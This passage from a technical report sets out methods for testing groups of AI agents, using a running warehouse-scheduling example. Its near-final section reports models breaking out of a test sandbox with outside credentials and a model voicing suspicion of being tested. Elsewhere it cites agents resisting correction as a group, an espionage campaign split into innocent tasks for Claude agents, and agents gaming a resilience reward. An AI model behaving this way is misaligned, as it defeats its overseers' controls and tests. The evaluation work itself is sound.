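Tilli proposes measuring the properties that make agents cooperate or fail to cooperate. This takes research on both how a property affects what happens in a group and how strongly a given agent has it. As an example of the first, Piatti and colleagues found that agents preserve a shared resource better when they consider what would happen if everybody acted as they do. The properties fall into five clusters. The warehouse tests in the table are invented.

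| Cluster | Example of a property | Possible test in the warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Basic motives | Impartiality | Two suppliers that differ only in name offer the same swap |
| Modelling itself and others | Judging who can be trusted | The agent chooses between partners with different records of kept promises |
| Communication and commitments | Keeping promises at a cost | A better offer arrives after the agent has promised a slot |
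| Norms | Acting against others' violations | One firm's agent cheats another in view of the tested agent |
| Strategy | Resistance to exploitation | A partner repeats an unreasonable demand ten times |

A tester can check one property in many different settings, so a quirk of wording is less likely to decide the result. The tester can also separate ability from tendency, for example by ordering an agent to deceive a partner in a simulation to see whether it can, and giving it the opportunity without the order to see whether it does. Tilli does not claim that more of each property is better. An agent that never gives in to a partner is hard to exploit, but may also be hard to make deals with.

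Traits that look harmless or even good in a single agent can combine badly. In Huynh and colleagues' game, if one player stops paying a round early and the other five pay exactly the equal share, the pool receives 5 × 20 + 18 = 118, two short of the target. At p = 0.9, each exact payer's expected savings then fall from 20 to 2. Players who routinely overpay would have covered the gap, although they would score worse on a test for waste. Such failures did occur in groups that mixed two models.

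Rules can also combine badly with agents. Cobben and colleagues tested prompts that described binding agreements, expecting them to improve outcomes. In Chicken, a game in which two players head for a collision and each hopes the other will swerve, models that were told the other side would swerve often went straight, and collisions rose from 6% to 38%.

Tilli accepts that simulations are valuable for checking whether agents with known properties interact as predicted, but she would not base an evaluation on them. That seems right as a long-term aim. For now, nobody knows enough about how agents' properties produce group outcomes to use those properties to predict how a Monday in the yard will go. The operator therefore has to rely mostly on whole-group tests and use property tests to find out why an agent failed.

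### A procedure for a small team

Two people at the warehouse operator could test a new scheduling agent in a few weeks. One would work with the supplier developing the agent, while the other would build the hidden tests and not discuss them.

The tester begins by listing perhaps six kinds of situation, such as ordinary slot trading, a late lorry, a crowded cold room, a shared repair crew, a disputed delivery and a joint purchase. The developer may practise on the first four, but the tester hides the last two entirely, which is stricter than the Concordia contest. The tester also withholds versions of the first four that use different firms, wordings, orders of options and numbers of lorries. The agents should not know which round is the last, except in a few tests of how they behave when they do.

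The agents can be tested with scripts, other developers' models, old versions of the firms' own agents, and staff who play a supplier by hand. The first two also serve as partners in training. Useful scripts include one that books only what it needs, one that always double books, one that copies what most others did the day before, and one that cooperates until the final day. If the situation is simple enough, the tester can calculate the best reply to each script and see how far the agent falls short of it. Every script needs a few trial runs first to confirm that it behaves as intended.

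At least one whole family of partners should stay hidden from the agents until testing, because new members of a familiar family may share its habits. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) provides some evidence that the source of partners matters. In its simulated moon landing, one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters. Simmons and colleagues trained agents with partners that had humanlike reaction delays and limited perception, then tested them with 50 new partners. These agents matched the strongest alternatives, and their training method was the only one whose results did not depend on how the training partners had been made. The evidence is preliminary, and the test with people is still to come. A slow partner is easy to add in the warehouses, for instance a script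 that takes twenty minutes to answer.

Three or four property tests are enough to start with. Keeping promises when doing so puts the agent at a disadvantage and resisting exploitation both matter in almost any trade. Persuasion and norm enforcement are also worth testing because the Concordia entries were weak in both. In a persuasion test, the agent alone knows that a bay is closed and has to convince a sceptical partner. Each test should have about ten wordings.

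The tester then runs the agent in resident and visitor mode and records its savings, its partners' savings and whether the yard cleared by noon. If the yard clears in 16 of 20 runs with known partners and 12 of 20 with new ones, chance could explain the 20-point difference, because its standard error is about 14 points. With 100 runs of each kind, the standard error falls to about 6 points. Ten runs with each of ten new partners are also better than 100 runs with one.

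The table shows invented results for four agents, as the percentage of runs in which the yard clears by noon.

| Known situations, known partners | Known situations, new partners | New situations, known partners | Both new | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 88 | 87 | 84 | Little overfitting |
| 95 | 58 | 91 | 54 | Overfitting to partners |
| 94 | 90 | 59 | 56 | Overfitting to situations |
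| 61 | 60 | 58 | 57 | A weak agent, but not an overfitted one |

The score can also fall because the hidden tests are harder. Running a simple booking program through the same tests helps to check this. If the program's score falls by 5 points with new partners and the agent's falls by 37, harder tests explain little of the agent's drop.

An agent that does well as a resident and badly as a visitor probably relies on partners like itself. One that does well as a visitor while its hosts' savings fall is probably exploiting the hosts. If an agent's score drops when only the wording or the order of options changes, it has learned features of the prompt.

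Once the developer has changed the agent in response to the hidden tests' results, those tests are no longer a fair test of how it handles partners and situations it has not met. The tester should keep a second hidden set for the final decision and replace it after use.

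## Measuring how a group takes a disruption

Counting the mornings when the yard clears by noon shows how often a group fails, but not how. An average has the same limitation. Suppose two networks normally unload 10 lorries an hour, and each loses a conveyor after three hours.

| Hour | 1 to 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First network** | 10 each | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.8 |
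| **Second network** | 10 each | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 7.8 |

Two groups of agents each unload 78 lorries in ten hours, but the first ends the day working normally while the second has come to a standstill. After six hours the second group is well ahead, with 60 lorries unloaded to the first group's 40, perhaps because its agents keep up the pace by filling spare bays that nobody clears.

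A test therefore has to run well past the disruption, and it is hard to say in advance how far. MASTOC-LLM, a simulated commons in the CoMSES Net model library, has produced four recurring patterns of collapse in preliminary experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek R1. The patterns set in at different times depending on the length of the agents' memory and whether the agents could communicate.

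### Two curves and one score

*Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI* (Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2021) defines resilience for groups of learning agents and reports that groups that collaborated coped better with changes in their environment. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a resilience score that also covers groups of people and groups that mix people with AI agents. Its term "cooperative resilience" means resilience in the same sense as for the warehouses, but applied to a group's joint welfare.

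The tester runs the group without the disruption and records some measure of welfare over time, such as lorries unloaded per hour. This is the reference curve, R(t). It shows what the group normally does, which need not be ideal. The tester then repeats the run with the disruption to get the performance curve, P(t). Three times matter:

- t_i is when the disruption hits.
- t_f is when performance reaches its lowest point.
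- t_r is the end of the recovery period. The tester sets it, and the group need not have recovered fully by then.

The failure profile F is the area under P between t_i and t_f, divided by the area under R over the same period. It gives the share of normal performance that the group kept on the way down. The recovery profile G is the same ratio between t_f and t_r. A value of 1 means the group did as well as if nothing had happened, and a value above 1 means it did better. With Δt_f = t_f − t_i and Δt_r = t_r − t_f for the lengths of the two periods, the score is

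J = (t_i + F·Δt_f + G·Δt_r) / (t_i + Δt_f + Δt_r).

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues took this formula from a 2014 paper by Ayyub on systems exposed to several hazards. Suppose the disruption comes at step 100, the low point is at step 120 and the test ends at step 200, with F = 0.6 and G = 0.8. Then J = (100 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.8 × 80)/200 = 176/200 = 0.88.

If the same episode starts at step 300 and ends at step 400, J = (300 + 12 + 64)/400 = 0.94, although the group responded in the same way. The first term counts all the time before the disruption as full performance, so scores are comparable only if disruptions start at the same step. The tests must also end at the same step. A group disrupted at step 100 and back to normal from step 200 would also score 0.94 if the test ran until step 400. Removing t_i from both the numerator and the denominator gives 0.76 for the original episode whenever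 it starts.

J has a more basic problem when the reference curve is flat. F·Δt_f + G·Δt_r is then everything the group did after the disruption as a share of its normal rate, so J is again the average. Both networks in the table score 0.78, but their profiles differ. The first has F = 0.30 over two hours and G = 0.84 over five. The second has F = 0.69 over seven hours and no recovery, because its lowest point is the end of the test. A tester should therefore report F, G and the two durations beside J.

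### Several indicators and several shocks

A second indicator can expose a late collapse that the first one misses. If the operator also tracked free bays, the second network's trouble would show by the fourth hour. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested their score in an orchard from the Melting Pot suite, where apples grow back faster if more are left and a tree disappears once agents have eaten its last apple. They used four indicators: apples per agent, trees per agent, how equally the agents ate, and how hungry they were. Each indicator has to be scored so that higher is better.

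They combine the indicators' scores with the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For 0.88 and 0.50 this is 2/(1/0.88 + 1/0.50), or about 0.64, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.69. They chose it because a low score on one aspect of welfare should count heavily. For example, a yard that works quickly while the food in its cold room spoils should not get a middling score. If the second score were 0.05, the ordinary mean would still be 0.47, but the harmonic mean would be 0.09.

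For two disruptions in a row, with scores J₁ and J₂ on one indicator, the combined score is

(J₁ + J₂)/2 × (1 + J₂ − J₁),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 gets 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, and one that goes from 0.8 to 0.6 gets 0.56. The rule rewards learning, but it overdoes it, because a group that scored 0.8 both times gets only 0.80. It can also mistake a late disruption for progress. If the tester counts time from the start of the run, the identical responses at steps 100 and 300 score 0.88 and 0.94, and the rule adds a bonus for the difference. Each disruption needs its own clock.

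In the 2024 tests, scores mostly fell as disruptions became stronger or more frequent, but agents trained by reinforcement learning scored higher after three mild losses of apples than after two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute this to the reward for improvement. Chance could also explain it, since the curves were averaged over five episodes.

### People and GPT-4 agents in the same orchard

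*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 agents in an orchard game with six trees and room for 64 apples. The researchers told the human players to collect as many apples as they could, and each player saw only the surrounding area. A program that harvested greedily was present throughout. The researchers also removed apples one, two or three times per episode, taking each apple with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%, which made nine settings. They tested both groups with and without communication. When communication was allowed, people exchanged short voice messages and agents sent texts of up to 50 words.

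People scored higher than the agents across the settings, and their scores stayed high as the disruptions got worse. Communication helped people only a little and the agents much more, but the agents' scores still dropped sharply when losses were both frequent and severe. When they communicated, both people and agents mostly described what they saw and seldom proposed or confirmed an agreement.

The agents usually stripped the orchard by the end of an episode, so the researchers used only people in a second experiment, which was four times as long and had slower regrowth. Groups that could talk scored above 0.79 in all nine settings. On average, about a quarter of the apples and 60% of the trees were left.

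The samples seem to be small. The baseline uses five episodes from each of the four groups, and the paper's main text does not state how many people took part. Everyone played the settings in order from mildest to harshest, so people had the most practice when the disruptions were worst. GPT-4 dates from March 2023 and is several generations behind current models. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that its weaknesses may extend to other LLM agents that plan, reflect and remember, but an experiment with one old model cannot establish that.

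The baseline affects what the scores mean. In 2024 each group's reference curve came from its own undisturbed runs. To set one standard for all groups in the comparison, the researchers averaged each group's five episodes, took the median of each averaged curve over time, and used the median of the four results. This makes the groups comparable, but the scores then reflect ordinary behaviour as well as the response to a disruption. If the common reference is 40 apples and a group always keeps 30, both its profiles are 0.75 even when the disruption did it no harm. The agents' low scores may partly reflect overharvesting that would have happened without a disruption. Reporting scores against both the group's own baseline and the common one would help to separate the two effects.

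The 2024 definition is better for calculating the score, because the 2025 paper prints each profile as the integral of P/R without dividing by the length of the period. Applied literally to the worked example, with P/R steady in each period, the 2025 formula gives a J of about 27.

### The score as a training target

If designers reward a group for a high resilience score, the group may find an unwelcome way to get one. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, ranked 500 recorded episodes by resilience and derived a reward from the ranking. Several versions of this reward produced agents that scored high on resilience but hardly ate, because leaving the apples alone kept the orchard safe. The researchers therefore considered earnings, collapses and consistency as well as resilience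 when choosing a version. The version they chose also rewarded each agent for its own apples.

In a larger orchard with four agents, they compared this version with ordinary training over 50 episodes each. The mean resilience scores were 0.89 and 0.81, a difference that was not statistically significant. But agents ate the last apple in only 6 episodes with the new reward, compared with 25 under ordinary training. This was the most important result, yet it barely showed in the average scores, much as the standstill did not show in average output. The tester should calculate a score for every run and report how many runs collapsed.

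According to the 2026 paper, calculating the score requires knowing when the disruption began and seeing the full state of the system. A tester who causes the disruption knows when it began, but an operator watching a live network may not. The warehouse operator also cannot see the firms' stock or instructions, so it would have to use indicators such as waiting times and missed deliveries.

### Choosing the disruptions

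A resilience score describes a group's response to particular disruptions. The six below are a reasonable start for the warehouses.

| Disruption | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an agent | A repair agent is offline all morning | Whether others take over its commitments |
| Replace an agent | A supplier switches models overnight | Whether partners adjust to new habits |
| Cut a channel | Repair notices stop reaching the schedulers | Whether the information has another route |
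| Remove resources | Two loading bays close | Whether the agents share what is left |
| Add a selfish partner | A new supplier double books every day | Whether the others keep cooperating |
| Combine two | Bays close while the calendar is down | Whether the remedy for one fault depends on the part that the other disabled |

Testing a group against only one kind of disruption is risky. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) describes tests in which some agents made frequent errors. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical groups, where one agent directs others that also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other layouts. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 29,000 runs in which messages between agents were lost, delayed or damaged. Flat groups completed 53.0% of their tasks under these faults,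 while hierarchical groups completed 3.2% and groups that worked in sequence completed 3.3%. The two papers used different systems and tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable, but a firm that tested only for faulty agents might well choose the layout that copes worst with message faults.

Which message a tester removes matters as much as the decision to cut a channel. In administrative tasks, the sequential and hierarchical groups still succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs when an observation from a tool went missing, but never when the final handover of evidence was lost. Flat groups succeeded at least 94% of the time in the latter case because the evidence could still arrive by another path. Of the failures for which Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign. The share was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing. Tests should therefore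 include incomplete messages as well as missing ones.

The strength of a disruption is easier to interpret when compared with what the group needs. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, did this with a simulated fishery in which five agents together need 35 units of fish a round. In the first version, the lake could sustain a catch of 50. In the second, the supply declined during the game but averaged exactly 35 a round, so the agents had to save early. In the third, the sustainable catch fell to 28, and fishing alone could not feed all five. Letting the agents pass their own laws raised the share of runs that lasted without starvation from 52.5% to 75.0% in the first version, though that gain is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It made little or no difference in the other two. Testing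 only with plenty of fish would have given a misleading picture of how such laws work in a shortage.

Combined disruptions can do much more damage than single ones. Lee and colleagues tested MA-Mesh, the system that replaces faulty agents, alongside EvoMAC, which does not replace them. On desktop software, EvoMAC completed 73% of tasks when undisturbed, 48% when agents were shut down, 52% with corrupted prompts, 64% with corrupted outputs and 24% with all three faults. If each fault had cut the success rate by the same proportion as it did alone, EvoMAC would have completed about 30%. The difference is well within the variation between trials, so the faults may have acted independently. A result far below such an estimate would suggest that one fault was disabling the group's defence against another.

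Some disruptions should differ from those the agents trained on. After training with a single removal of apples, the agents in the 2026 orchard study faced three disruptions in sequence: another removal, a period of slow regrowth, and 150 steps in which one agent moved at random. The warehouse tester could hold back two of the six disruptions until the final test.

### Random samples and searches for the worst case

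After choosing which kinds of disruption to test, the tester has to pick their times, targets and strengths. Picking these at random shows how the group usually copes with disruptions of that kind, provided the random picks resemble what will happen in practice. Random tests can easily miss rare disasters, as any short trial can. If one disruption in a hundred would make the group collapse, the tester would need about 300 random tests to reduce the chance of never seeing a collapse to 5%.

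*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* used searches to generate two deliberately harmful kinds of interference, with each result guiding the choice of the next test. One search was greedy and considered only the next step, while the other trained an adversary that could accept little harm now in order to do more later. For physical conditions, the study took the worst of 50 random draws, which requires less computation.

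The warehouse tester could start with 20 random disruptions, keep the three that did the most damage, vary the timing and target of each, and repeat. The tester has to set limits first, such as one agent and two bays for at most three hours, because an unlimited search would only show that closing every bay stops the yard. The result is the most damaging disruption found within those limits, though a longer search might find a worse one. Averaging it with the random test results would be meaningless because it doesn't measure how likely the damage is. The search is suited to testing against a minimum level of performance that the group must never fall below, while random tests are better for deciding how much ordinary loss to allow.

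### Measures for agents with bodies

Two other measures separate things that J combines. The robustness study just described starts a new episode from the disturbed state, adds no further interference, and totals the reward from there. This total measures only recovery, whereas J also counts the initial fall.

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) adapts three of Woods's four senses of resilience into separate measures for embodied agents, which act through a physical or simulated body. Recovery cost is the extra planning, movement and risk needed to get back on track, relative to the work that remained. Instability is how much the course of a task changes when its wording or conditions change slightly. Stress capacity is the highest level of disturbance, from 0 to 1, at which the system still meets minimum standards of progress, safety, stability and recovery cost. The ResMAS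 score does not show this limit because it averages accuracy over all failure rates. The researchers tested ten methods for controlling simulated household robots on 400 tasks, five of which methods appear here.

| Method | Recovery cost | Instability | Stress capacity | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 6.5 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 38.5% |
| CoPAL | 11.9 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 55.8% |
| AgentEvolver | 19.2 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 48.8% |
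| InnerMono | 43.5 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 49.5% |
| Reflexion | 57.3 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 56.3% |

No method was best at everything. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost of these five but completed the fewest tasks, so a low recovery cost is not enough by itself. Improving one property could worsen another. A change meant to help a system under heavy stress raised its completion score from 0.83 to 0.92, but also raised its recovery cost from 37 to 100.

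J is a better measure of the warehouses' joint welfare because it can include how fairly the firms share the bays. The embodied measures were designed around completing a task, and they need detailed logs and an LLM to judge progress. But J doesn't include effort unless the tester makes it an indicator. Without that indicator, a network that recovers by noon because six people worked through the night would score the same as one that recovers by itself. The operator could borrow recovery cost, measured in staff hours, and stress capacity, the number of closed bays at which the yard stops clearing by noon.

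### Whose welfare counts

All these scores depend on what the tester decides to count. In the orchard comparison, equality fell slightly when players could communicate, probably because they kept the greedy program away from the apples. The lower equality counted as a loss, though keeping the program away may have saved the trees.

A group can also recover by getting rid of members. In Rehm's third fishery, two changes each raised the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, or 11 of 40. One gave the agents more time to reason, and the other gave them a shared reserve of 100 units. With extra reasoning, all 11 successful groups had reduced their membership. With the reserve, ten of the 11 kept all five members. The success measure counted only starvation as a failure, so both changes scored the same. A per-agent measure can even rise when a group expels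 someone, since 20 apples are 4 each for five agents but 5 each for four. The tester should keep dividing by the original number of members and record what happens to those who leave.

The score leaves out effects on outsiders unless somebody adds them. If the two rival repair firms agreed on high prices and a newcomer undercut them, a quick return to the agreed prices would count as an excellent recovery of the firms' joint income. The OpenAI agents that replaced their erased message board within days were resilient in the same sense. For the warehouses, the operator could add an indicator for the people who pay, such as the average repair bill. It should also decide before the test which activities it wants to survive a disruption, because a low score is the better result when the activity is price fixing.

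## Deciding what the tests allow

After testing the agents with unfamiliar partners and disruptions, the warehouse operator has to decide whether to let them work, give them more to do, or take them out of service. Test results support that decision only for the group of agents tested, in conditions similar to the test. Even then, they cannot rule out a certain rate of failure.

### Testing agents and testing groups

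Each of the nine firms could test its own agents, and all twelve agents could pass, but agents that are safe individually can still fail together because of how they interact. Reid and colleagues call this problem the agent-system evaluation gap. Such failures usually take time to develop and spread, so a test that marks one agent's answers to a list of questions will generally miss them. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling all the agents as they will be configured in use, together with the systems they share, and running them for many rounds in a controlled setting that closely resembles the real one.

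Anderson cites Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude to split an espionage campaign into innocent-looking tasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. Anderson also cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can resist correction as a group even when each one accepts it individually.

A firm cannot fill the gap by citing the system card for its agent's model. In August 2026, Anderson found only one multi-agent test in system cards, Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic tests in Claude Opus 5's card.

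### What a clean record proves

Suppose the operator tests 300 interactions, each a complete dealing between agents such as a swap of bay slots, and none fails. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, that is 4.9%. A group that fails more than 1% of the time would therefore produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the operator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After n clean runs, the limit is

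1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299 as the number of clean runs needed for a limit of 1%.

At 10,000 interactions a day, a failure rate of 1% means 100 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the operator can't promise that after only 300 clean runs. To promise at most one failure a day, the operator would need about 30,000 clean runs.

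The usual formula for error bars doesn't work when a test records no failures. It estimates the standard error as √(f(1 − f)/n), where f is the observed failure rate and n is the number of runs, so it gives zero uncertainty even after only ten runs without a failure. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this kind of interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

To show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%, a tester needs 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do, according to *CORE-RL* (2026). The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance, because adding more until the results look good gives a poor group several chances to pass. If the developer repairs an agent after a failure, the tester has to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

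### Repeated runs

Runs of the same scenario are rarely independent. If the agents cope with a late lorry once, they will probably cope with it again. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. For 30 scenarios run 10 times each with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 runs count as about 55 independent runs, and the limit rises to roughly 5.5%, or 550 failures a day.

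The table uses the same correlation and the 3/n rule.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Worth in independent runs | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 30 | 10 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 30 | 100 | 59 | 5.1% |

Going from 10 to 100 repeats costs 2,700 extra runs and gains almost nothing. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show why. When an agent attempts M tasks N times each, the variance of its average success rate is

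(τ² + w/N)/M.

Here τ² measures how much the true success rate varies between tasks, and w is the average variance between runs of the same task. Repeating tasks reduces only the w/N term, while adding new tasks reduces the whole expression. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore write more tasks and repeat each one fewer times.

The tester can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because there are no failures to compare. They could estimate it from an earlier version of the group that did fail, or assume the worst case, in which runs of the same scenario always agree. Each scenario then counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains for related test questions. The 300 runs count as only 30 observations, and the limit is about 10%.

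Evidence on the usual size of the correlation is mixed. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) reports that intervals miss the true value far more often than they should when they treat related computer tasks as independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured design effects of at most 1.15 across 19 combinations of agents and test conditions. But that figure covers the dependence between successive missions, so it does not justify counting ten repeats of one scenario as ten independent runs.

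### Rare and serious failures

Ordinary runs provide little evidence about very rare failures, but a test designed to provoke a failure can provide much more. In an example based on Kaur's figures, such a test makes 90% of unsafe groups fail and 10% of safe ones. If a group survives the test once, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the tester instead watched ordinary runs, in which an unsafe group fails once in 1,000 runs and a safe one half as often, it would take about 4,400 runs without a failure to lower the odds by the same factor.

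The procedure has to distinguish good groups from bad ones. If 90% of both fail it, passing it is no evidence that a group is good. The warehouse tester could check this by trying the procedure on one group with a planted fault and one without. The cap on bookings still protects the cold room against overflow better than a clean record does.

### What more runs cannot settle

A narrow interval applies only to the group of agents that the tester ran, and the network may soon contain a different group. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, and the same is true of an unrepresentative mix of partners. Hidden partners help, but they are only a sample of what people can build today. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a handful of others. Six months later, it may compete for scarce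 slots with dozens of agents, whose strategies have adapted. If a partner also has a reason to hide an ability, no number of tests can prove that it lacks the ability, although one example is enough to prove that it has it.

A larger population can behave differently even if every agent stays the same. Willis and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite write strategies for sharing a common resource. In groups of four, the strategies did well in every mixture of selfish and public-spirited users. In groups of 64, the total payoff was only halfway between the worst and best possible, even when every user was public-spirited.

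Changing the model can have just as large an effect. Anthropic tested successive models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), where they could complete most tasks only by breaking out. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This was an improvement, but a test of one version would have been a poor guide to the next. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier report from the institute where Reid and colleagues work, advises treating an agent with even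 a reworded prompt or a new tool as a different agent.

The operator should therefore state the conditions along with the figure, for example, "The failure rate is below 5.5% with 95% confidence, for these twelve agents on these model versions, with up to 70 lorries a morning, in situations like the 30 tested."

### Deploying in stages

Organisations usually approve a new system after listing everything it may do and assessing the risks. Reid and colleagues observe that nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent, so many projects either never leave the experimental stage or survive only with very narrow permissions. One alternative they suggest is to treat the agent like an apprentice and gather evidence over time, although an agent, unlike an apprentice, cannot be held accountable.

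The 2025 report recommends four stages: simulation, a realistic but isolated test, a limited pilot with extra supervision, and full use with monitoring. Each stage checks the findings of the one before, and people should investigate any discrepancy before going further.

The operator can use the limit on the failure rate to set the size of the pilot. Suppose the firms can tolerate ten failed interactions a day, each small and easy to correct. With a limit of 5.5%, that allows about 180 interactions a day. The 2025 report also suggests multiplying a failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor, to allow for differences from the real world. Multiplying an observed rate of zero still gives zero, so the operator should apply the factor to the limit. A factor of two raises the limit to 11%, which allows about 90 interactions a day. The figures below are invented.

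| Stage | What the agents may do | Enlarge if | Pull back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and isolated test | Run whole mornings in a copy of the yard | The limit is 5.5% or lower and no run falls below the agreed floor | A run falls below the floor |
| Supervised pilot in one warehouse | Complete 90 interactions a day, with staff approving every purchase | Results match the simulation for 20 mornings | More than ten interactions fail in a day, or any medicines spoil |
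| Pilot with normal supervision | Complete 90 a day, with staff approving only irreversible steps | Results stay the same for 40 more mornings | The same, or one firm's savings fall by a tenth |
| All three warehouses | Complete more each month, as the evidence allows | New tests support a lower limit | The same, or a firm changes its agent without notice |

Twenty mornings without a failure are weak evidence on their own, because they are compatible with failures on up to 14% of mornings. The 1,800 interactions on those mornings count as far fewer independent ones, because a bad morning affects many at once. The pilot is mainly useful for showing whether the simulation was realistic, and its small volume keeps any losses low.

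Every change of model, partner or rule requires new tests. After a model change, the whole group should go back to simulation, since the other agents' responses may change too. A new partner can start with a few interactions a day while the existing agents continue as before. A new rule, such as a higher fee for unused slots, needs a simulation with agents that try to profit from it.

### Who can impose the stages

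Under the warehouses' common rules, no firm can test the whole network, because it cannot inspect or copy its competitors' agents. Reid and colleagues recommend that the shared agreement make joint testing compulsory and that the platform provide an isolated environment where everyone's agents can interact and all participants can see the results. The warehouse operator can provide this environment and make joint testing there a condition of using the bays. It can also require firms to give notice before changing their agents, and repeat a few fixed tests every week to detect unreported changes.

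The operator earns more when more lorries pass through, so it has its own reason to enlarge too early. The nine firms could give an outside reviewer the power to refuse an enlargement. Pulling back should be easier, and the duty manager should be able to order it without asking all nine.

Where no common agreement exists, a firm can phase in only its own agent's exposure. Reid and colleagues suggest a written policy on which unfamiliar agents the firm's agent may deal with, how much it may commit, what checks come first, and what behaviour ends the relationship. The firm can test its agent against partners it builds itself, but the results depend on the firm's guesses about how real partners behave.

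### Competition and scale

Critics may object that staging is too slow when competitors are moving quickly. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks says that being first to market matters (quoted in Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, 2026). He adds that a capability does little for an industry while only 200 organisations have it, so delay also harms users.

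In the warehouses, the operator can hold all nine firms to the same stages, so no firm loses ground to a competitor by waiting. Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models also suggests that staging need not take long, but it is weaker evidence. The company gave selected partners access in April 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. It widened the programme from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in early June, and days later released a version with added safeguards to everyone. The stages took about two months in a very competitive market, but they were meant to prevent misuse by people, and the speed of the release does not show that two months was enough.

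The objection that a small pilot hides what happens at large scale is harder to answer. Willis and colleagues' simulation of users who copy successful strategies supports the objection. The table shows total payoffs on their scale, where 0% is the worst possible result and 100% the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster together | 57% | 23% |
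| Sharing a limited resource | 91% | 15% |

A successful pilot with four agents would have been badly misleading in all three games. Extra supervision can also hide problems, since staff may settle conflicts that the agents would otherwise have to resolve. The invented plan therefore includes a pilot with normal supervision before any expansion.

The best reply is to test large groups in simulation before the pilot begins. Willis and colleagues asked each model to write its strategies once, as programs, so running groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 took little compute. The warehouse tester could do the same to look for a size at which cooperation breaks down. The study's games have only two moves and no communication, and Willis and colleagues present their results as signs of risk rather than precise predictions. A good simulated result with 64 agents would therefore not justify expanding the pilot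 from 12 agents to 64 at once. The operator could add two or three agents at a time and test a larger group before each step. It could also give the pilot fewer bays, so that its agents compete for space as hard as they would in the full network.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can apply this table to the warehouse network before each expansion. If the evidence in the middle column is missing, the restriction in the right column applies.

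| Question | Evidence to ask for | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tester run the whole group? | Records of full mornings with all twelve agents and the real calendar software | Do not deploy |
| Who defined failure, and when? | A floor and a threshold that the firms agreed before testing | Agree on them and test again |
| How many independent runs were there? | The number of scenarios, the repeats of each and the assumed correlation | Count each scenario as one run |
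| Is the possible number of failures tolerable? | The limit on the failure rate multiplied by daily interactions | Reduce the volume |
| What prevents rare disasters? | Hard limits, such as the cold-room cap, that held when testers tried to break them | Leave those actions to staff |
| Can the agents work with strangers? | Results with partners hidden from the developers | Admit no new partners |
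| Can they take a disruption? | The fall, the recovery and the number of collapses, reported separately | Stay in the pilot |
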